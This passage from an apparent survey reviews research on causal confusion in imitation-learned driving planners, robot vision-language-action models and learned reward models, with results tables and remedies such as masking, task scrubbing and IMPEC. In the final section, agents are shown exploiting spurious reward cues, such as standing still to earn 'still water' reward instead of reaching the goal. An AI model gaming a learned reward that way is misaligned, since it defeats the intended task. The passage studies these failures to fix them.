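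The method keeps a feature if at least one variable of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's first few actions. Otherwise it masks the feature. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings, this almost never masks a feature that the expert uses. They assume, among other things, that the expert uses the same rule throughout, relies only on information that comes from the underlying state, and reacts within a fixed number of steps. The method can still keep a feature that the expert ignores.

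They tested the method in *CartPole*, where a moving cart has to balance a pole. The image included a square whose colour showed the previous action. The method masked the right feature, and the imitator did almost as well as one for which a person had covered the square. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and the position of a red dot showed the previous action. The method again did much better than ordinary cloning, but a gap remained, probably because the features were not fully disentangled.

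Designers who use this method have to record the true state and set it freely at the start of each recording. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real road they would have to start some recordings with a pedestrian just in front of a moving car.

### A robot distracted by cubes

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the search over features to a more complex system. Their method, Causal-ACT, builds on the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which plans several robot movements at a time. In a simulation, one arm of a two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other arm. Six other cubes lay in the same places throughout training but were absent from the main test.

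| Method | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, other cubes present | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| ACT, other cubes removed | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, other cubes present | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Causal-ACT, other cubes removed | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask, other cubes removed | 91% | 82% | 48% |

With the other cubes gone, the ordinary ACT robot still usually reached for the right cube but could not finish the task. This looks like a loss of skill rather than pursuit of a wrong goal.

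Causal-ACT masks the features that an image network extracts, and Chen and colleagues argue that these features need not be disentangled. They prove that the rule mapping the real causes of the expert's action to that action is well defined even when the features influence one another. The proof does not guarantee that the search will find those causes. With 153,600 features, the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

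A random mask already raised the success rate from 23 to 48 percent, so much of the gain came from training with randomly hidden features, and the search added the rest. How impressive this is depends on whether the other cubes were present when the robot tried out the masks. If they were, a mask that let the robot rely on them would not have lowered its reward. If they were absent, the search used trials in the test conditions, which ordinary ACT did not have.

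Varying the other cubes during training also worked, but only when the training scenes were close enough to the test. When training scenes had one to six cubes, with each number equally likely, ACT succeeded in 91 percent of tests without the other cubes. When there were always six, with varying colours and positions, it succeeded in 34 percent.

### Planning a route without a camera

Driving systems often receive their own speed, acceleration and direction as numbers, and sometimes their past path. In 2023, researchers found that a simple network called AD-MLP, given only this kind of information, could do as well as leading planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path because a human driver had produced it and it might give away the answer. Their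 version, Ego-MLP, received the car's motion and a navigation command but no images.

The benchmark is *open-loop*, which means it compares a planned path with the path the human driver took next, without using the plan to move the car. The table gives the average distance between the two paths over the next three seconds. VAD is a camera-based planner.

| Planner and input | Average error |
|---|---|
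| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m |
| Ego-MLP: own motion, no cameras | 0.35 m |
| VAD: cameras and own motion | 0.37 m |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m |
| VAD with its speed input set to zero | 6.16 m |

A good planner needs the car's speed as an input and should plan a shorter path when that input is zero, so VAD's sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself. The result with blank images is more worrying, because VAD's plans hardly changed even though it could no longer detect anything around the car.

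This is partly because the car drives straight in 73.9 percent of the benchmark's data. Li and colleagues also found that Ego-MLP's plans crossed the edge of the road 2.93 percent of the time, compared with 1.59 percent for UniAD, a planner that uses cameras. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones raised its rate from 2.47 to 3.71 percent. The cameras therefore helped the car stay on the road, but this benefit barely showed in the usual measure of error.

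Speed is also a cue that a network can recover from several successive images, even if the designers remove the speed reading from its input. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes how a network can infer its car's past motion from the shifting positions of irrelevant objects, and uses a semantic mask to prevent this.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the planner into two branches. One plans from the scene without the car's motion data, the other uses that data, and a further part combines their plans. On nuScenes, this planner's error was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.61 for VAD. With speed set to zero, its error rose to 4.08 metres and VAD's to 5.54, an increase of about ninefold for both.

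In Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the plans do move the car, Tang and colleagues found a somewhat clearer benefit. Setting the speed input to zero cut VAD's driving score by 67 percent, from 44.35 to 14.63, and the new planner's by 60 percent, from 49.47 to 19.91. The new planner still has access to speed, so the split can weaken the shortcut but can't rule it out. Some information about the car's motion might also leak into the scene branch, because that branch learns partly by copying features from the other one, though Tang and colleagues consider this leak negligible.

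Open-loop error can also miss a planner's reliance on irrelevant objects. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed detected objects one at a time from the internal list of a trained planner, SparseDrive, and measured how much its plan changed. They then used each object's position, motion and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the car. On average, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. Masking the irrelevant objects changed the open-loop error by less than 0.1 metres. If the formula for physical relevance misses a way an object could affect the car, the audit treats that object's influence on the plan as spurious.

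### Seeing the obstacle and driving on

The newest driving models build on networks already trained on images and text, and some write out their reasoning before they plan. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, Alpamayo-1.5, in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car would have hit the obstacle in 58.1 percent of the model's plans.

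The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple classifier could determine almost perfectly from the model's visual features whether one was present. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of written reasoning that called for a stop from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but changed the planned driving distance by only 0.41 metres. Removing the car's record of its own speed changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

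The model was also able to brake hard enough. Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged but, as it generated a plan, steered it away from paths that would hit the obstacle. When this guidance used the obstacle's exact position, the share of colliding plans fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent. In 24 simulated drives in which the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the unguided model hit the vehicle 13 times and the guided one never did. As with the coin detector in CoinRun, the network had the information it needed, but its policy made too little use of it.

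This fault is hard to detect in tests on ordinary recordings. On a set of recorded scenes with stationary objects near the car's path, only 2.5 percent of the model's plans would have hit one. Human drivers rarely get into situations where they have to brake hard, so the recordings contain few cases in which continuing at the same speed is badly wrong.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) created such cases by inserting pedestrians and cars into the vehicle's path in real driving scenes. They tested six models, including two versions of Alpamayo. For the other four, seeing a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Alpamayo 1.5 improved by 35.7 points on scenes like those it had trained on, but 62 percent of its plans were still unsafe.

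These results do not show that speed was the cause, because a model that has rarely seen emergency braking may not have learned when to do it. Better examples should help in either case. Theodoridis and colleagues used the edited scenes to briefly retrain the part of one model, ReCogDrive, that produces its actions. The model learned to brake hard for imminent hazards, including new kinds of object and hazards in unedited scenes, and its ordinary driving barely got worse. The retraining changed the situations in the model's training data but not the kind of input it received.

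### Copied rules and learned goals

It is harder to attribute a proxy goal to these imitators than to an agent trained by reward, because behavioural cloning scores each action by its resemblance to the expert's and ignores the outcome. A car that brakes when its brake light is on has learned a rule for choosing actions, but it does not try to bring about any particular state of the light or the road. When the copycat robots fell over or never moved, those were capability failures. A car that drives smoothly into an obstacle looks more competent, but its behaviour could be predicted either by a goal of maintaining speed or by a rule of repeating recent actions, which requires no goal.

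An imitator might still learn something goal-like from an expert that pursues a goal in many situations. To find out, researchers would have to block the imitator's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another. Most of the experiments on causal confusion measure only prediction error, reward or collisions.

Training by reward can correct some of these mistakes, because the agent experiences the results of its own actions. A car that waits for its brake light before braking would crash and lose reward. de Haan and colleagues found a similar benefit with GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner acts in the environment. A second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. In Hopper, adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to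 GAIL, although GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts to learn the task.

But interaction does not always help. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) tested GAIL with misleading features in the observation and under test conditions that differed from training. The table gives the average rewards when the misleading feature was the previous action.

| Task | GAIL, ordinary test | GAIL, previous action added | With planning, previous action added | Expert |
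|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 579 | 1,717 | 3,570 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,059 | 1,367 | 3,890 | 9,892 |
| Walker2d | 3,847 | 2,052 | 3,891 | 4,585 |

The two findings are compatible, because interaction can correct reliance on a cue only if that reliance lowers the learner's reward during training. The CoinRun agents also interacted with their environment, but going right led them to the coin in every training level they survived.

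For the "planning" column, Qi and colleagues had the agent generate several candidate actions, simulate what would follow from each, and choose the one with the highest predicted reward, instead of simply taking the action its policy proposed. This recovered much of the loss in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but less in Hopper, where results varied widely between runs. The method requires a simulator of the task, and it predicts reward using a function learned from the expert's demonstrations.

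## Robot arms trained without joint readings or with altered camera input

A robot arm usually receives camera images of the scene and sensor readings of its joint angles, its gripper's position and how far the gripper is open. The sensor readings, called *proprioception*, help with precise movements, but like a car's speed reading, they can also provide a shortcut. If a pen is always at the same height in training, the robot can learn to lower its gripper to that height without looking for the pen.

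A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images, a written instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel" and, usually, proprioception. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to produce movements. Two widely used examples are π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn mostly by behavioural cloning, from recordings of people operating robots remotely, so they are prone to the same causal confusion as driving models trained this way.

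### Removing the joint readings

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. All the training recordings came from a table 80 cm high, and the researchers then changed its height. The results below give the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Joint readings | Wrist cameras | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
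|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | One ordinary | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Shifted to match the table | One ordinary | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random height errors of up to 5 cm added | One ordinary | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Removed | One ordinary | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed | Two wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

When the researchers shifted the height reading by as much as they had moved the table, the robot succeeded every time (second row). The unfamiliar reading had therefore caused the failures.

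Across several tasks and robots, removing the readings raised the average success rate from 0 to 85 percent at new heights, and from 6 to 64 percent when objects or arms were moved sideways. For a shirt-folding robot whose arms were up to 15 cm out of place, removing them raised the success rate from 18 to 83 percent. Two other policy designs improved by similar amounts on the pen task, so the problem is not specific to π0.

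More varied recordings helped much less. Policies that kept the joint readings and trained at ten heights from 75 to 84 cm succeeded in only 12 percent of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the training range, so variety might still work if it covered the conditions the robot will meet. In CoinRun, a narrow range of coin positions was enough, perhaps because the agent-centred view hides the character's overall position, while joint readings give a robot the exact position of its gripper.

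The researchers counted all failures the same way, so these success rates do not show whether the failing robots moved competently to the wrong place or lost their skill.

### Relative movements and wide-angle cameras

Removing the joint readings helped only when the policy expressed its actions as movements of the gripper from its current position, such as 5 cm down. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also tried absolute gripper positions, absolute joint angles and changes in joint angles. Without joint readings, the policies using these three alternatives succeeded in every trial under familiar conditions but in none under changed ones.

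It is easy to see why absolute positions fail, because the right position changes with the table. Changes in joint angles fail for a less obvious reason. The gripper's movement Δp depends on both the change in the joint angles Δθ and the current angles θ:

Δp = f(Δθ, θ)

If the table and the gripper are both 10 cm higher, a wrist camera records the same image. The policy outputs the same change in joint angles (Δθ), but because the arm is bent differently, the gripper ends up in a different place relative to the table. Similarly, hiding direction worked in Simple Zelda because the researchers had changed the controls along with the image.

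The second condition was that the cameras show everything relevant to the task. The best setup had one wide-angle camera above each gripper and another below it. The next table gives success rates on the pen task without joint readings.

| Cameras | New heights | Holder moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
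| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

Removing the overhead camera made a larger difference in harder tests. The success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent with the table at 100 cm, and from 0 to 80 percent with the holder 20 cm from its usual place.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues suggest that moving the table makes the overhead picture unfamiliar, while the wrist cameras move with the gripper and capture much the same scene as in training. Another possibility is that a policy without joint readings may still have inferred the gripper's height and position in the room from the overhead picture. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the designers had to change the cameras as well as remove the joint readings.

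### What a robot loses without its joint readings

In familiar conditions, these robots' success rates changed little, falling from 100 to 97 percent for folding shirts and rising from 90 to 93 percent for fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. But Zhao, Lu and colleagues warn that moving the robot and its table to a new background may require more training. When a two-armed robot used only one arm, the other sometimes moved unexpectedly. *GeoProp* (2026) points out that relative movements also have a drawback, because they give the policy less access to the arm's absolute position.

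Other experiments showed that removing joint readings can do much more harm. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, π0 had an average success rate of 94.5 percent without the readings and 93.8 percent with them. But when *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a much smaller model on the same four groups of tasks, removing the readings lowered its success rates from 85–100 percent to 2–44 percent.

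On recorded demonstrations, the small model predicted the right movements about as accurately without joint readings as with them. The version without readings failed only when it controlled the arm. The experimenters took situations from just before its failed grasps and let both versions continue from there. The version with readings completed 94 percent of these attempts, and the version without them 6 percent. Joint readings can therefore help a robot recover from small errors that do not appear in the recordings. π0's size and earlier training may explain why it did not have the same problem.

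Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, found a smaller benefit with π0.5. On 45 simple kitchen tasks in simulation, the model succeeded in 54.6 percent of trials without joint readings and 55.7 to 57.7 percent with the current readings, depending on where they entered the network. On tasks with two or three stages, the last eight readings raised success from 28.4 to 39.0 percent when they entered at the best point. Repeating the current reading eight times gave only 30.8 percent, so most of the gain came from information about recent movement. But the tests resembled the training data, so the model could score well on them by using either a useful skill or a shortcut.

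Joint readings can also make a robot ignore what its cameras show. *ReViP* (2026) describes tests in which the scene no longer matched the arm's progress, such as when the robot had dropped the object it was carrying. In 46 of 50 trials, the model π0 continued to the destination anyway. Setting the readings to zero partly corrected this but damaged the model's general ability. This is a harsher test than training a model without readings, because π0 had already learned to use them.

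*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. As a gripper closes, only a few pixels in the image change, but the reading of how far it is open changes clearly. Training can therefore reduce the policy's error faster by using the readings, and the network learns less from the images. Lu, Xia and colleagues replaced the actions of a vision-only policy with those of a policy that had both inputs, for ten steps at a time. This did little harm during a steady movement but lowered success when the robot had to locate an object and change direction.

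Their remedy keeps the readings but slows learning from them when the robot's motion is changing. A separate network estimates the probability ρ of such a change. During training, the method multiplies each update to the part of the main network that processes the readings by 1 − ρ and a constant. If ρ is 0.9, that part learns a tenth as fast as it does during steady movement.

| Input and training | Pick and place | Push past a wall | Threading |
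|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 91.8% | 63.2% | 43.6% |
| Images and readings | 78.4% | 54.4% | 33.2% |
| Images and readings, with slowed learning | 94.2% | 73.6% | 53.0% |

Deleting the joint readings worked better than using them naively, but slowing the learning worked better than either. The advantage remained when objects started in places outside the training range. The readings were therefore useful in these tasks, but the network came to depend on them too much. Randomly hiding the readings during training worked even better on the wall task, at 79.2 percent, but less well on the other two.

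### Datasets that tie a task to a camera angle

A robot can also ignore its instructions and infer the task from the scene. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced this to how researchers assemble large robot datasets. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million recordings from many smaller collections, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. The team analysed 27 of these collections and found that the images within each one varied far less than those in ordinary image datasets, and that different collections hardly overlapped. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which collection a recording came from, which narrows down the task.

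Three models trained on this data were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The spoon task came from one sub-dataset, and the Coke task occurred only in another.

Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and camera angle with *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or angles, it is

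4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety, in bits, of tasks and angles within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset contains one task filmed from one angle, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each contains four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, in every combination, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

In the second case, the angle still reveals the sub-dataset perfectly. It still provides one bit of information about the task, but angles and tasks both vary more than before. Variety within separate sub-datasets therefore weakens the link between angle and task, but breaking it requires sub-datasets that share tasks or angles.

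The researchers tested this in LIBERO by filming two groups of tasks from different ranges of camera angles, then swapping the angles. Policies relied less on the shortcut when each group had more varied angles or when the two ranges were closer together. But more variety could also make performance worse. When the researchers gave every task its own angle, increasing the number of angles from two to ten, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA failed every swapped test.

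They also trained π0 to do two tasks on a real arm, with each task filmed from a different angle. The shortcut score in the next table is a human rating of how much the robot did the task that matched the camera angle rather than the one it was instructed to do.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with angles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one angle each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |
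| Plus artificial images of each task from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The recordings of the third object gave the robot practice at doing the same thing from both viewpoints. This practice carried over to the original tasks, even though the recordings never showed either task from the other angle. Designers may therefore not need to record every combination of task and viewpoint.

### Different models trained on the same data

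The training data are not the only cause. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, with a different camera angle for each task. They then swapped the angles and recorded which bowl the gripper was nearer to when it first closed. This measure distinguishes robots that attempt the wrong task from those that simply fail.

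When the two angles differed most, π0 went for the wrong bowl in 99 percent of swapped trials and π0.5 did so in 100 percent. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never went for the wrong bowl, but it completed only 10 percent of the swapped tasks, so most of its failures came from a lack of capability. π0 and π0.5 behaved more as if they had a wrong target, although cloned policies may only be following a copied rule.

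The researchers then replaced the vision-language network inside SmolVLA. With the previous version of that network, the robot followed the camera angle in 45 percent of trials, though the rate varied widely between training runs. With Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the networks compared, the robot often took the shortcut. A network's size and general ability therefore did not reliably predict whether the robot would follow its instructions.

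Gerigk and colleagues blocked the influence of one input at a time on successive layers of the network to see where the shortcut arose. In the early layers, the images moved the representation of the action towards the task that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction moved it back. In models that often took the shortcut, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

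### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues used these findings to develop *task scrubbing*, which changes how the network learns from images without deleting any part of them:

1. The network turns each camera image into a set of visual features. The method averages these features across the image and all the cameras.
2. A small classifier tries to identify the task from this average. It receives no instruction, so it can use only the visual features.
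3. Ordinary training makes the classifier better at this. At the same time, the method reverses the classifier's training signal before passing it to the visual part of the network, which therefore changes in ways that make the classifier worse.
4. Meanwhile, the whole model learns to predict the demonstrator's actions. As the visual features keep changing, they become an unreliable guide to the task, while the instruction stays the same. The model therefore learns to rely more on the instruction.

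The full training objective is

L = L_action + wL_task

where L_action is the error in predicting actions, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of scrubbing. The classifier is needed only during training. Some models keep their visual networks fixed, so the researchers give these a small trainable layer that scrubbing can change.

Each cell in the table gives the rate in LIBERO before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 is the version with the older vision-language network.

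| Model | Followed the camera angle | Completed the instructed task, angles swapped | Completed the task, familiar angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5 combines very different results. Scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third, the robot still followed the camera angle in about 90 percent of trials.

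In a different simulator, a robot had to place a block on the left or right, and during training the background colour indicated the correct side. Scrubbing stopped π0 from following the background and raised its success rate with swapped backgrounds from 0 to 62 percent, but its success rate with the original backgrounds fell from 94 to 85 percent.

On a real two-armed robot, the researchers paired each side of the table with a cup colour and a background. SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in every trial where they were swapped before scrubbing, and in none afterwards. Its success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, and SmolVLA's rate rose from 47.5 to 92.5 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, but the change is large.

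The cue was still present after scrubbing, since newly trained classifiers could reliably identify the task from the visual features. The original classifier had failed because those features kept changing during training, which presumably made the cue hard for the policy to use as well. Like the re-encoded mazes, this result shows that designers can change which cue a network relies on without removing information.

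Directly penalising the network for paying attention to images was less effective. The penalty made the action representation much more sensitive to the instruction in every model tested, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68 percent of swapped trials. As with the Pong agents' importance maps, the amount of attention an input receives only partly shows how it affects the action.

Choosing w is difficult in practice. Gerigk and colleagues chose it separately for each model and setting, partly by looking at results with the cues swapped. A designer who doesn't know the spurious cue can't run that test, and the researchers have not found a reliable way to choose w from familiar conditions alone. They also tested only pairs of tasks. In a larger dataset, the scene may legitimately help identify the task, and scrubbing might then interfere with useful information.

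### Deleting inputs from a general-purpose robot

Gerigk and colleagues object to permanently removing inputs such as joint readings, because other tasks may need them. The evidence supports this objection for general-purpose robots. The pen robot did very well without joint readings, but readings helped with threading when training kept the robot from neglecting vision in favor of them, and recent readings helped with multi-stage kitchen tasks. A designer can safely remove an input only if none of the robot's tasks needs it, so fewer inputs can be removed as the number of tasks grows.

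Designers can't delete some cues, such as camera angle or direction in Zelda, because they affect the whole picture. With a camera angle, designers can only change the view, vary it or train the network to rely on it less.

For a robot with one narrow job, though, deletion has the advantage of ruling out the shortcut, provided the robot can't recover the cue. Scrubbing leaves the cue available, and one of the π0.5 runs kept using it. Deletion also needs no tuning against the spurious cue. It was the simpler and safer choice for the pen robot because the wrist cameras showed everything relevant.

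### Hiding the wrist camera while the robot places an object

In *AC-VLA*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) compromised by hiding an input during only part of each training task. They studied a problem that occurs when a robot has to combine familiar steps in a new way. For example, a robot that learned to put cream cheese in a bowl may head for the bowl even when told to put the cheese on the stove. The wrist camera shows the cheese in close-up while the gripper holds it, and in training the cheese always went in the bowl.

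Their method masks the wrist camera during training whenever the robot is placing an object. The robot still receives wrist images while reaching and grasping, and the wrist camera stays on throughout deployment. The outside camera can still show which object the gripper is holding, so the cue is still available but less prominent.

With π0.5, masking alone raised success from 35.5 to 47.3 percent on one set of new combinations and from 46.6 to 67.0 percent on another. Success on familiar tasks fell only from 97.4 to 96.5 percent. The full method also trains on separate "pick" and "place" segments with their own instructions, which raised success on the two sets of new combinations to 64.2 and 73.3 percent. On a real arm, the full method raised success on two new combinations from 35 to 82.5 percent, while success on familiar tasks fell from 93.7 to 88.7 percent.

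Removing the wrist camera reduced π0.5's success rate on familiar tasks to between 0.1 and 2.9 percent. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of a shortcut, but a robot that needed a close view to grasp objects would also fail without the camera. The smaller model in *Let It Be Simple* still succeeded in 53 to 96 percent of trials without its wrist camera, so the effect of removing an input also depends on the model and its training.

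### Predicting the task without its appearance

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead teach the network to separate what is happening in a scene from how it looks. Their method, DILL, first alters the viewpoint, background, camera properties or image quality of short robot recordings. One network learns to give the same code to different-looking versions of the same recording, while another learns to give the same code to different recordings with the same alterations. A further training term discourages overlap between the two codes.

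The robot's policy then learns to predict the first code for the next few moments of the task. It chooses its action from this prediction and a representation of the current scene. Training separates this representation from the appearance code. Once trained, the policy can run without the two coding networks.

In a LIBERO test with swapped camera angles, DILL raised the robot's success rate from 0 to 58 percent and cut how often it did the wrong task from 73 to 5 percent. Predicting the future was not enough by itself, since a version that predicted ordinary video features, which mix task and appearance, still never succeeded and did the wrong task 65 percent of the time.

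Results on a real robot suggest that separating the codes matters more than prediction. The researchers paired target colours with viewpoints in training, then swapped the pairings. The standard model succeeded in 29.7 percent of trials, DILL in 80.2 percent, and a version of DILL that used the code for the present instead of the future in 83.3 percent. Neither version of DILL took the shortcut in any trial. Prediction may have helped with other visual changes, such as shadows and clutter. Full DILL scored about five points higher on these, but the results varied by about that much.

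DILL also outperformed other models in simulations with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, averaging 69.1 percent compared with 57.7 percent for the next best model, OpenVLA-OFT. An ordinary policy trained on the same altered recordings scored only 38.2 percent, so the extra variety alone does not explain the gain. Without visual changes, however, DILL scored 81.6 percent and OpenVLA-OFT 95.3 percent.

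Designers who use DILL must still decide which visual changes the robot should ignore. Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another. A robot trained to ignore the colour of a table mat, for example, might have trouble with an instruction to put the block on the blue mat.

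## Learned reward functions that latch onto an extra feature

Driving and robot policies usually learn from recordings of good behaviour. When good behaviour is hard to demonstrate or define in a formula, engineers can instead ask people which of two attempts is better and train a network to predict their answers. This network, called a *reward model*, then scores an agent during reinforcement learning. The reward model's input can differ from the agent's, so engineers have two observation functions to choose, and a spurious cue in either one can cause problems.

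### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives each step of an attempt a number, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's score R. In the standard method, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the scores of attempts A and B determine how likely a person is to prefer B:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

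The probability that a person chooses option B over option A is 50 percent if their scores are equal and 88 percent if B scores two points more. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the agent to earn a high score.

A comparison shows which attempt a person prefers but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison involves a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model can predict every answer from colour alone. If the robot later finds a small red box beside a large blue one, the reward model may assign a higher reward to picking up the red one.

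If a robot trained on this reward model learned to fetch red boxes, it would be pursuing what it was rewarded for. This would not be goal misgeneralization, which assumes a correct reward in training. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Tien and colleagues call the robot's problem *reward misidentification*, in which the reward model predicts new comparisons well but an agent that maximises the model's score does badly at the real task. The cause is often causal confusion, as with the imitator that brakes when its brake light is on.

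### A glass of water that settles at the goal

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study this problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign that it has arrived. But a reward model that favours still water also rewards the agent for stopping in the wrong place.

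A simplified calculation shows that the reward model does not have to ignore the goal for the agent to do so. Suppose that it gives *a* points for each step at the goal and *b* points for each step with still water. If the agent stops only at the goal in the comparison data, the two features almost always occur together, and training mainly fixes their sum:

a + b = 1

Suppose also that an attempt lasts 30 steps and the goal is ten steps away. An agent that goes to the goal collects about 20 points, while one that never moves collects 30b. Standing still therefore yields more reward whenever b is above two-thirds, even if the reward model also gives some reward for reaching the goal.

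The cue fails because the agent looks for the easiest way to earn the learned reward and finds behaviour that was rare in the comparisons. The water tasks are the same in training and testing, so a change in the environment can't explain the failure. The researchers collected attempts from an almost random agent, a partly trained one and an expert. They limited low-scoring attempts to 10 percent of the data to imitate real settings in which failures are harmful or expensive. The limit probably made the confusion worse, because low-scoring attempts are the most likely to include still water away from the goal.

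In the other three tasks, the spurious cue was the goal's usual position or colour, which was present in 90 percent of training levels but not in testing. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the true reward over five runs. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of seeing an improvement at least this large if the new method were no better.

| Task | Spurious cue | Ordinary method | New method (IMPEC) | p-value |
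|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Random obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moving goal | Goal's usual position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Yellow | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Upper wall | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

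The ordinary method's results varied widely in the water tasks because some reward models learned the intended goal and others learned the spurious one. As with the maze agents that learned to find a line, the same observations and a similar training process could lead to different goals.

### Ranking attempts to find the right cue

The new method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), keeps the water in the reward model's input but chooses the comparisons more carefully. It maintains a list of attempts ranked from best to worst. A person compares each new attempt with a few already on the list until its place is clear. Its rank then implies how it compares with every other attempt on the list, without further comparisons by the person. A ranking of 30 attempts with no ties gives 435 pairwise preferences.

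IMPEC's reward model maintains a range of plausible network weights instead of a single set. IMPEC also chooses which attempt to rank next, picking the one whose rank should most reduce this uncertainty. An attempt that stops in the wrong place would be a good choice, because a reward model that favours the goal would rank it very differently from one that favours still water.

Both methods were allowed the same number of questions, 300 in the simpler tasks. In a separate test with 25 runs of each version, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times. IMPEC without the ranking and the implied preferences also failed six times. These differences are suggestive but small. The ordinary method improved with more data, though it still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons and needed about 1,500 for its results to vary as little as IMPEC's.

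IMPEC can choose only from attempts already collected. If none of them stops away from the goal, no ranking can show that still water is the wrong target. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti also kept comparison errors rare. They warn that the method may be sensitive to such errors, since one wrong answer can misplace an attempt relative to many others.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad robots

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated robot tasks. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers added random actions to an expert's behaviour to produce attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to pick the better attempt in each pair. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons.

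| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
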